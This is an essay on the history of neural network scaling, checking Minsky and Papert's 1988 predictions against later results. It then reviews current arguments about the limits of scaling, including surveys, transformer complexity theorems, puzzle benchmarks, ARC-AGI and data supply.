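The 1986 revival depended on an idea rather than on faster computers. Computers had become cheap enough for psychologists to own, which brought in more people, but a large machine of 1965 could have run the decisive experiments. No earlier machine could have produced the 2012 result. Training the ImageNet network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than ten million times as many as NETtalk, and would have taken the VAX over 100,000 years.

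Data mattered as much as computing power in 2012. The 1998 network had 60,000 training images, and on problems of that size it only matched the support vector machine. A network of 60 million weights needs far more examples to generalise, and nobody had assembled a million labelled photographs before Li. Even with that many, Krizhevsky and his colleagues had to add shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies to keep the network from memorising the collection.

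Ideas contributed less to the second revival. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that a deep network learns well if each layer is first trained on its own, without labels, by a method descended from the Boltzmann machine. This idea did the most for morale and persuaded a number of researchers to try deep networks again, but it turned out to be unnecessary. The 2012 network trained all its layers at once by backpropagation, a method Hinton had never much liked.

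Patient funders made a difference both times, though their effect is harder to measure. Charles Smith, formerly of MIT, helped to finance the PDP group through the System Development Foundation in California. Werbos says he asked Smith in about 1981 for money to apply the same method to layered perceptrons, and that Smith thought the idea workable but would not fund a civil servant. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a small programme under Hinton, whose members included Le Cun and Bengio, when proposals on neural networks had poor chances elsewhere. The sums were small compared with what companies spent after 2012, but they kept a few people and their students working on networks until the data and graphics cards arrived.

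## What Minsky and Papert predicted in 1988 and what happened

MIT Press published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, two years after backpropagation had revived neural networks. Minsky and Papert kept the original text and added a prologue and an epilogue. In the prologue, they explained that they had considered updating the theory but thought little of significance had changed since 1969. In the epilogue, they explained why they expected the PDP group's results not to last. Papert made the same case for general readers in an essay that year.

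Minsky and Papert saw two ways to extend small networks: make one network much bigger, or organise many small ones into a larger system. They chose the second. They offered a "research conjecture" about the first, which concerned hill-climbing methods that improve a network by many small steps. They conjectured that "no such procedures will work very well on large-scale nets", except on problems "of low order in some appropriate sense". These methods include backpropagation and annealing, which mixes in random changes and gradually reduces them. Engel (1988) was then trying annealing on parity, in *Teaching Feed-Forward Neural Networks by Simulated Annealing*.

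The "sterile" passage of 1969 was too vague to score. The 1988 forecasts are much easier to check.

| Forecast | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent will get stuck in local optima | Wrong for large networks, right for networks barely big enough for their task |
| Sampling noise will drown the signal on large problems | Wrong for most tasks, right for parity |
| Parity will become intractable as inputs grow | Right when the training data give only the final answer |
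| Small successes will not extend to realistic size | Wrong, though scaling is expensive |
| Uniform networks must give way to many specialised parts | Wrong about the network, partly right about the system around it |

### Local optima

Minsky and Papert objected that backpropagation, a quick way to compute the slope of the error, doesn't stop gradient descent, which trains a network by following that slope, from getting stuck in a local minimum. The PDP group had rarely met this problem on small networks, but Minsky and Papert expected theoretical obstacles on larger and deeper ones.

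In practice, making networks larger helped training. Training that reaches weights where every slope is zero is trapped there only if the error curves upward in every direction. If each direction were independently as likely to curve upward as downward, the chance of a trap would be one in four with two weights and one in 10^301,030 with a million. The directions aren't independent, so this is only an intuition. Yann Dauphin and colleagues checked it on networks small enough to measure in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014). Zero-slope points with high error usually had many directions in which the error curved downward, and those with few such directions had low error.

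Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran a harder test in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so a network could only memorise them. Standard networks still reached zero training error, the lowest possible, so gradient descent had not got stuck. Groups led by Simon Du and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu proved in 2019 that gradient descent reaches zero training error in certain standard kinds of network if they are wide enough. The proofs require networks far wider than real ones, so they explain the experiments only in general terms.

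One likely reason extra units help is that a large network contains many smaller ones, and only some of them need favorable starting weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin (2019) trained image networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Networks with 10 to 20 percent of the original weights or fewer did as well as the full networks. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues never trained the weights. By deleting connections from a large random network, they found a part that matched a standard trained network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet.

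Minsky and Papert's worry does apply to networks with no spare units. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir (2018) trained networks to imitate another network of exactly the same size, so a perfect solution had to exist. With between 6 and 20 hidden units, they found traps, and training fell into them more often as the number of units grew. Adding one or two spare hidden units made this much rarer. Also in 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a huge range of other problems for which no fast method is known. The theorem concerns the smallest network that could fit the examples, and practitioners avoid the difficulty by using a much bigger one.

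By 2025, builders of very large networks were spending much of their effort on preventing sudden increases in error during training and little on escaping local optima. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported as an achievement that no such increase occurred while it trained Kimi K2, a network with a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion word fragments.

### Sampling noise

The PDP group could compute the exact slope for its exclusive-or network because there were only four possible images. Realistic inputs have too many possibilities to do this. For example, there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 squares, so training must estimate the slope from a sample. Minsky and Papert expected the random fluctuations in such estimates to swamp the slope as problems grew.

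This is wrong because sampling error depends on the size of the sample. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of a billion as in one of a million. Similarly, the noise in a slope averaged over B examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, however many inputs are possible. That noise should be compared with the slope itself.

Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured that ratio in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). The number of examples worth averaging before each change of weights ranged from hundreds for handwritten digits to millions for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Harder tasks had noisier slopes, as Minsky and Papert supposed. But larger networks had noisier slopes mainly because they had reached a lower error, and computers could handle the larger samples.

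OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) is a fair example of the scale involved. Its input was 2,048 word fragments at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it had about 10^9,600 possible inputs. Training adjusted its 175 billion weights in about 94,000 noisy updates, each based on 3.2 million fragments, for a total of 300 billion.

### Parity

The argument from noise does hold when the slope itself shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, and parity is a task of that kind.

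If each white point is +1 and each black point is −1, parity is the product of all the points, which is +1 for an even number of black points and −1 for an odd number. For any function that ignores one of the points, each image can be paired with the image that differs only at that point. The function has the same value on both images and parity has opposite values, so the correlation between them across all images is exactly zero. A network that has learned to use 29 of 30 points therefore still has zero correlation with parity, and its performance doesn't show that it is close to a solution.

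On n points there are 2ⁿ parity tasks, one for each subset of points that might count. The slope for a given weight has two parts. One is the same for every task, so it carries no information about the task. The other is the correlation between the correct answers and a function g, which describes how the output changes with that weight. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². The mean square correlation is therefore that average divided by 2ⁿ, and the informative part of the slope is typically 2^(−n/2) times the size of g. With B examples the noise is about 1/√B, so detecting this part takes roughly 2ⁿ examples.

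| Points | Informative part of the slope | Examples needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | about 16 |
| 30 | 1/32,768 | about a billion |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had trained a network on parity with four points, where the signal is strong. Minsky and Papert were right that this success would not extend to many more points. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah (2017) proved a bound of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, and in their experiments training at 30 points did no better than guessing. The calculation does not involve the number of weights or layers, so a bigger network doesn't help.

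However, parity is not a hard problem in itself. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and schoolbook elimination can find the relevant points from slightly more examples than there are points. For 30 points, that means a few dozen examples instead of a billion. The limit also applies only to methods that learn from noisy averages. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon (2020) proved that a specially designed network, trained on one example at a time, can learn anything any efficient method can learn. Nobody trains such networks in practice, because the designer has to build the learning method into the starting weights.

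Minsky and Papert's exception for problems of low order has held up well. If the answer depends on only k of the n points, the number of possible tasks falls from 2ⁿ to the number of ways to choose k points. For 50 points, that is 19,600 when k is 3 and about 10 billion when k is 10. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks do learn such tasks when k is small. The number of training steps grows roughly as a power of n, with the exponent set by k, and the error stays flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

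The best remedy also comes from the 1969 book, in which Minsky and Papert pointed out that a program reading one point at a time needs only one bit of memory to compute parity. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2025) proved the counterpart for training in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. A simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns parity quickly if the training data include the running parity after each step, but it runs into the exponential barrier if the data give only the final answer.

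The barrier matters less for ordinary uses than it might seem, because most things people want machines to learn have two properties that parity lacks. Changing one dot in a photograph of a dog, for example, leaves it a photograph of a dog, and a network that has partly learned to recognize dogs already does better than chance.

### From toy problems to realistic size

Papert thought recent connectionist theories might be "built on quicksand", because they rested on toy problems and no analysis showed that performance would hold up at realistic size. He added that networks, like programs that search by brute force, "scale very badly". This was the most important of the 1988 forecasts because it implied that researchers and funders should not try to scale networks up.

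An early counterexample came from backgammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network called TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. In the early 1990s, a version trained on 300,000 games lost to strong human players by 13 points over 51 games. A version trained on 1.5 million games, which also used a short search through possible replies, lost by one point over 40 games. These results don't separate the effect of more training from that of the search, but the network had 80 hidden units, as NETtalk did, and played a whole game at close to the top human level.

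TD-Gammon also weakens Papert's remark that the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In the discussion of his essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, Yuxi Liu estimated that training TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ operations and thought $10,000 of 1970 hardware could have done it in a day. He assumed that hardware cost one dollar per million operations a second, which is far too low. A machine that did about a million operations a second cost millions of dollars in 1970 and would have needed more than seven months for the training.

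From 2017 researchers measured how performance changes with size, which is what Papert had asked someone to analyse. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found smooth curves for translation, speech, images and text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next word fragment, with power laws. As a function of computing power C the rule was

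loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Using ten times the computing power reduces the loss by 11 percent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89). Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the computing power, about a million times.

Small reductions in loss bring large gains in skill, even though such a rule could be said to describe something that scales very badly. In OpenAI's test, GPT-3's second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit additions right about half the time. The full version got all of them right. It had 175 billion weights, more than nine million times as many as NETtalk.

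The strongest evidence against Papert is a forecast made from small cases. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Scaling laws predict particular skills much less well. On one test of judging whether a bet had been wise, answers got worse as models grew, then improved again with GPT-4.

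The trend was real, but the people who trusted it made mistakes too. Kaplan and colleagues, who made the first fit to it, had advised putting most of any extra computing power into more weights, and this misled several laboratories about how to spend their money. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind varied weights and data more carefully and found that the two should grow in about equal proportion. Their model of 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, beat an earlier one of 280 billion weights that had used about the same computing power.

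The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. That is more than 10¹⁵ times the computation used to train NETtalk, and the training method is still gradient descent with backpropagation.

### One network or many parts

Papert argued for specialised parts because tasks learned in the same network can interfere with each other. Exclusive-or can be seen as two such tasks, answering yes when only the first point is black and answering yes when only the second is. Each is easier to learn alone than both are together. He called the extra effort a mild case of the difficulty of holding everything in the same weights, and recalled the theorem that joining two easy predicates can produce an arbitrarily hard one. He wrote that people put different activities into different rooms for a similar reason.

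Minsky had described the alternative in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which treats a mind as many small agents, each doing something simple. *Connectedness of Parallel Computers*, a research memo of the same period, applied that theory to hardware. It conjectures that large systems with common sense would divide into "agencies" that need to exchange little information, so that even in a computer with millions of processors, each processor would need only a fixed number of wires.

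Learning one task can interfere with another in a neural network. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) trained a network to add one to a number, then trained it to add two, and it lost the first skill almost at once. Researchers still struggle with this when a network must learn tasks one after another. Mixing the tasks during training largely avoids the problem, though, and at large scale the tasks begin to help each other. In *GPipe*, Yanping Huang and colleagues at Google (2019) trained one network of six billion weights to translate between English and more than a hundred other languages, and it did better than every network they had trained on a single pair of languages. This is strong evidence against the theory that superposition is costly.

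The hardware forecast also fared badly. A computer engineer replying to Liu pointed out that a typical network uses every weight for every output, so the speed of moving data to and from memory often limits it. Weakly linked agencies would not have that problem.

The same engineer gave the best practical defence of Minsky. Aircraft electronics, factory controls and car throttles, which the engineer had worked on, all consist of small specialised programs that pass results to one another. They work and use little memory. The engineer conceded that they need very clean measurements, such as an exact joint angle rather than a camera image, and that they don't extend to large, complex robots. So on this account Minsky was right about a large part of working automation, the part that doesn't involve perception.

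Game-playing programs give more support. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined one network with a search through possible moves. The network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the scale used for Go and chess players, and the program reached 5,185 with search. A player that far behind would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Current language models also call calculators, search engines and programming tools, and often produce and compare several attempts at a problem.

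Specialisation has entered the networks themselves too. Kimi K2 has 384 "experts", or sub-networks, in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each word fragment, so only about 32 billion of its trillion weights are active at a time. Training determines what each expert specialises in, and these specialities seldom match human skills. The idea came from the connectionists Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton, who published it in 1991. It saves computing power more than it prevents interference.

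Both tendencies appeared within a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, one of them only for geometry, which scored 28 points out of 42 after experts translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It did not use separate modules, but it still searched over several lines of attack.

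### Two ways to read the record

Liu judges the 1988 edition most harshly. He describes his essay as the "Minsky–Papert anti-scaling hypothesis explained, psychoanalyzed, and buried", and argues that essentially all of Minsky and Papert's predictions about what would not scale had failed by 2019. That is fair for local optima and sampling noise, since the decisive experiments date from 2017 and 2018. He is also right that their prediction about realistic size failed, but his date is a little early, because the accurate forecasts across large jumps in size came later. He is wrong about parity, a limit that researchers proved more firmly during the years when he says the predictions were failing.

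In his *Foreword* to the next reissue of *Perceptrons*, Léon Bottou (2017), who had worked with Le Cun on digit recognition, asked what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network research lacked in the sixties and again in the eighties, and that deep learning "probably" still lacked. He thought that whether the book killed research on perceptrons was the wrong question. One theme of his earlier talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015) was building on the work of others. Programmers constantly reuse each other's code, whereas a network of 1988 started from random weights for every new task. The outline of the talk links this theme to foundation models, networks that a laboratory trains once and others adapt to many purposes.

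That reading is generous and, I think, fruitful, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. If reuse was what was missing, it came from scaling up one network, the approach Minsky and Papert had rejected.

Bottou's question is still relevant to theory. Nobody derived the exponent 0.05 from first principles before measuring it. The experiment with random labels was a problem for learning theory because the same networks that could memorise noise also generalised well from real labels, and the usual measures of a network's capacity did not distinguish the two cases. Minsky and Papert said in 1988 that the field lacked a theory of which tasks suit which networks. The field now has parts of such a theory, and parity is among the best-understood tasks.

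### Asking for a theory before trusting a trend

Papert described two attitudes to a new kind of network. Until there is proof either way, the romantic assumes it is free of the limitations found in perceptrons, while the rigorous researcher allows that it may share them. The second attitude is a sound rule for what to assert, because nobody in 1988 could responsibly say that backpropagation would work on problems a million times larger.

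Minsky and Papert wrongly treated the lack of proof that large networks would work as evidence that they wouldn't. Their conjecture needed its own support, and much of what they offered came from very small cases, such as the slow training of the exclusive-or network, combined with theorems about machines with one trained layer. They extrapolated from toy problems to large ones while criticising connectionists for doing so.

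Minsky and Papert could have noticed this from their own experience. Papert wrote in the same essay that, even after years of work on perceptrons, they could take years to confirm one of their intuitions or discover that it was "seriously flawed". In the 1969 introduction, they had warned that common beliefs about computation often turn out "drastically wrong". Their example was that every computer scientist "knows" the work of solving n linear equations grows roughly as the cube of n, though nobody could prove it. That same year, Volker Strassen disproved this belief by finding a faster method. They also wrote in the introduction that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims in the field's early days were, on balance, more wrong than the enthusiasts.

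Researchers in 1988 could have run a better test, without any theory, by training the same kind of network on the same task at several sizes and plotting the error. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already published two points on such a curve for NETtalk, which made far fewer errors with 120 hidden units than with none. Two points were too few to establish a trend or show how a network with a billion weights would perform, but they went in the opposite direction from the forecast.

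## Present claims about the limits of scaling

People who doubt scaling today have much more evidence to draw on than Minsky and Papert had in 1988. They can poll colleagues, prove theorems about the networks in use, test those networks on puzzles, or estimate how much text and electricity remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two disagreements that are often confused: whether more data and computing power will keep bringing gains, and whether those gains will ever amount to AGI. Both camps expect benchmark scores to continue rising, so they mostly disagree about whether the improvements carry over to truly new tasks.

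### The AAAI survey

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI researchers, which surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of the field. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, presented the figure as a verdict that the industry was spending its money on a dead end, but AAAI had not asked respondents about that.

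The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 percent (some 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent (about 150) answered those on robots and other embodied AI. About 160 people probably answered the ethics questions, since most of the percentages in that chapter are exact multiples of 1/160. The 76 percent therefore probably comes from a few hundred people at most. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which leaves a clear majority. Self-selection is a more serious problem, and AAAI warned about it in its chapter on embodied AI.

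The wording is vague about both AGI and "current AI approaches." AAAI treated AGI as a concept with no formal definition or agreed test, so each respondent supplied their own. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models appeared. These are language models that learn, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out long intermediate steps before they reply. One respondent could have counted them as a current approach and another as a departure from it, and how the answer is judged now depends on which reading is used.

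Answers to another question hint at the reasons for the doubt. When asked what share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8 percent of respondents said at least half. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic, and that they needed to "truly understand, not just predict". She suggested using a symbolic program to check a language model's output.

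The closest thing to a later measure of expert opinion is the third report of AI100, a Stanford study that convenes a panel every five years. Michael Wooldridge, who had also sat on the AAAI panel, chaired the 12-member panel (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The report attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling. According to Smith's summary (2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*), scaling is now running into shortages of data and computing power, and the frontier is shifting towards reasoning. The report lists mathematics and software development, once thought out of AI's reach, among the fields that AI is already transforming. The panel did not vote on whether scaling leads to AGI, so the report does not show whether the 76 percent figure has changed.

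### Theorems about transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. In each layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that must answer immediately gets one pass through them, however hard the question is. Theorists have worked out a good deal about what one pass can compute.

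Uniform attention averages its inputs, which makes it poorly suited to parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. If 37 points out of 100 are black, the average is 0.37, and the network must answer differently for 0.37 than for 0.36 or 0.38. With 10,000 points, neighbouring counts differ by only 0.0001. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Michael Hahn (2020) proved that a transformer's confidence on such tasks falls towards chance level as the input grows. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. They kept its confidence high with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical models already contain. A transformer can therefore compute parity in one pass, but ordinary training would be unlikely to find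 the solution, for the same reasons that gradient descent fails on parity in any network.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved a more general result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If the numbers inside a transformer have only as many digits as it takes to count the input's positions, a network of threshold units can compute whatever the transformer computes in one pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, and its number of units grows only as a power of the input length. It is a multilayer perceptron, the kind of machine that Rosenblatt and Widrow could not train.

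No one has proved that fixed-depth threshold networks cannot decide whether a graph, a set of points joined by links, is connected. Deciding connectivity takes very little memory, and every other problem that needs so little can be translated into a connectivity problem. If these networks could decide connectivity for graphs of every size, they could solve all such problems. Complexity theorists believe they cannot, but Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume it.

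Each added layer can double the distance a transformer follows along a chain of linked points. In one layer, every point can look up where its neighbour points and so learn what lies two links on. The next layer extends this to four links, then eight, so ten layers cover a chain of a thousand links. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky developed this idea in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024). They also argue that a much shallower transformer of moderate width cannot do the same, but this depends on another conjecture, that many computers, each storing a small part of the data, need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of n to tell one ring of n points from two rings of half the size. This task closely resembles the one with the three-bar figure on which Minsky and Papert's neighbourhood detectors failed.

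Written intermediate steps give a model more computation, because every token it writes becomes input to another pass. Kim and Suzuki's proof about learning parity relied on this. To test connectivity, the model can list the points it has reached, adding one at a time until no link leads to a new one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved the general result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, without relying on any conjecture. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer can compute exactly what an ordinary program can compute in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length.

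One hypothesis behind this literature has now been refuted. In *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the computation required for self-attention must grow roughly as the square of the input length if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis says, roughly, that no method for solving the hardest logic puzzles does much better than trying every combination. The weaker and more trusted Exponential Time Hypothesis was for years a standard assumption in proofs that problems are hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the weaker hypothesis that month with a computer-checked proof, which also refuted the strong version. The theorem about attention is still a correct deduction, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think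 that faster exact attention is impossible.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A fixed-depth threshold network can do whatever a transformer does in one pass | Proved, for numbers of limited precision |
| One pass cannot decide connectivity on graphs of every size | Assumes that fixed-depth threshold networks cannot solve all small-memory problems |
| The layers needed grow with the logarithm of the distance to cover | Sufficiency proved; necessity assumes the conjecture about rings |
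| With enough written steps, a transformer can compute whatever a program can in polynomial time | Proved |
| Exact attention takes time that grows as the square of the input length | Assumed a hypothesis that is now refuted |

People have again drawn overly broad conclusions from results of this sort. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) argued in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so neither it nor an agent built on it can carry out tasks above a certain complexity. The premise is right, and the conclusion holds for a single token. But the computation adds up over a long answer, and an agent can also write a program and run it. Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models are allowed far too few tokens for the tasks in question. That may be true of a given model in a given year, but the limit depends on the token allowance, which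 has grown.

### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported the best-known failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

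On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly better. Both kinds failed almost completely beyond a certain puzzle size, around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. It seemed damning that the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning near the point of collapse and did no better when the prompt included the solution method.

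The result spread quickly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the most persistent public critic of language models, asked whether it was a knockout blow. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, presented it as a challenge to the idea that "GPT-4-style architectures" already contain sparks of general intelligence. GPT-4 was not among the models that collapsed in the original study.

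Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a half-serious note that lists an AI model as co-author. The note points out that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so the models scored zero for not solving them. It also objects that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

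The first objection is clearly correct. The second explains less than it seems to, because the collapse came before the answer itself would have exceeded the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for ten disks takes some 10,000 tokens, and the answer exceeds the limit only from about 13 disks.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of it. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models cannot be reliable over long outputs, because if each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of n correct steps in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Applied to the puzzle, this gives:

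| Disks | Moves | All correct at 99% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99 times in 100, whatever the size of the puzzle, would appear to collapse between seven and ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi with no change in how it reasons. This doesn't explain Apple's observation that a model produced about a hundred correct Hanoi moves in a row but failed after four or five moves of a river crossing. The error rate per move evidently depended on the puzzle, most likely because the internet has many worked Hanoi solutions and few river crossings of that size. This is fair evidence that the models of early 2025 relied on familiarity with a puzzle.

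LeCun's formula assumes that nobody corrects the errors. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, using a small, cheap model. Each call to the model asked for a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. If the model errs with probability e and its errors all agree, the wrong answer wins with odds of (e/(1 − e))³. For e = 0.002 that is about 8 in a billion, so the chance of completing a million moves without an error is more than 99 percent. The result shows that a small error rate per step does not have to make long tasks fail, but the prompts included the strategy for choosing the next move, so it provides little evidence about whether models can work out a strategy themselves.

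An older Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), tests understanding more directly. It added a sentence to school arithmetic problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and the added detail is that five of them are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy on problems with such additions fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst model and about 17 for o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. A 17-point drop is still large for school arithmetic, but the difference between the models suggests that better training reduces the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites this work and leaves open whether such failures reflect a basic limit or a problem that more scaling will fix.

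### ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a test designed so that memorised knowledge would not help. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the tasks easy, but GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, scored about 5 percent in 2024. For four years this was some of the clearest evidence that making language models bigger did not give them the ability to work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples.

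In a 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026. He complained that OpenAI had ended open publication at the frontier and drawn everyone into language models. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent on his test, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power per task. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance. Both camps still quote his conclusion that nobody could have achieved it by spending more computing power on GPT-4, and that the gain came from a new idea, letting the model search through possible lines of reasoning while it answers.

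ARC Prize, which now runs the test, made harder versions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3 scored 3 percent on the second version, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on it. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the aim by trying things. At its launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

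The same model scored 70.3 in one run and 100 in the other. The difference of nearly 30 points came from the software around the model, which decides what it sees, what it may store and how it can act. One could credit the 70.3 to scaling and the rest to engineering, but neither score supports the view, common as late as 2024, that tasks made to resist memorisation would resist these models for long.

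High scores on ARC-AGI do not yet show that models have what Chollet meant by intelligence, which is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. Developers know what kind of task the benchmark contains and can train for it without seeing the hidden ones. Scores have twice fallen to nearly zero when a new version came out, so each success was narrower than it looked. But models have reached high scores faster on each new version, taking about five years on the first, about a year and a half on the second and eight months on the third.

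There has been a similar retreat in mathematics. Many sceptics held that AI is good at finding counterexamples, which need only a wide search and a check, but poor at proofs, which need ideas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) tested this on the 300 open problems that papers mention most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. The claim was reasonable when there were few AI results to judge by, but this count goes slightly against it.

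### Text, electricity and money

Scaling could also stop because developers run out of data, computing power or money. This differs from a capability limit, which holds however much data and computing power a method gets. A person can believe that scaling would lead to AGI but that nobody will be able to afford it.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation from Kimi K2 gives a date of about 2029. The stock is about 19 times the 15.5 trillion tokens that Kimi K2 was trained on. If weights and data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, computing power grows as the square of the data, so training on 19 times the text would take about 370 times the computing power. The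 computing power used in training has recently grown four to five times a year, and at that rate the increase would take about four years.

The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, add images and video, or have models generate new material and keep what passes a check. Generating material works best in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and tests can be used to check the results, and less well in history or medicine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as unsettled whether synthetic data can fully replace human text.

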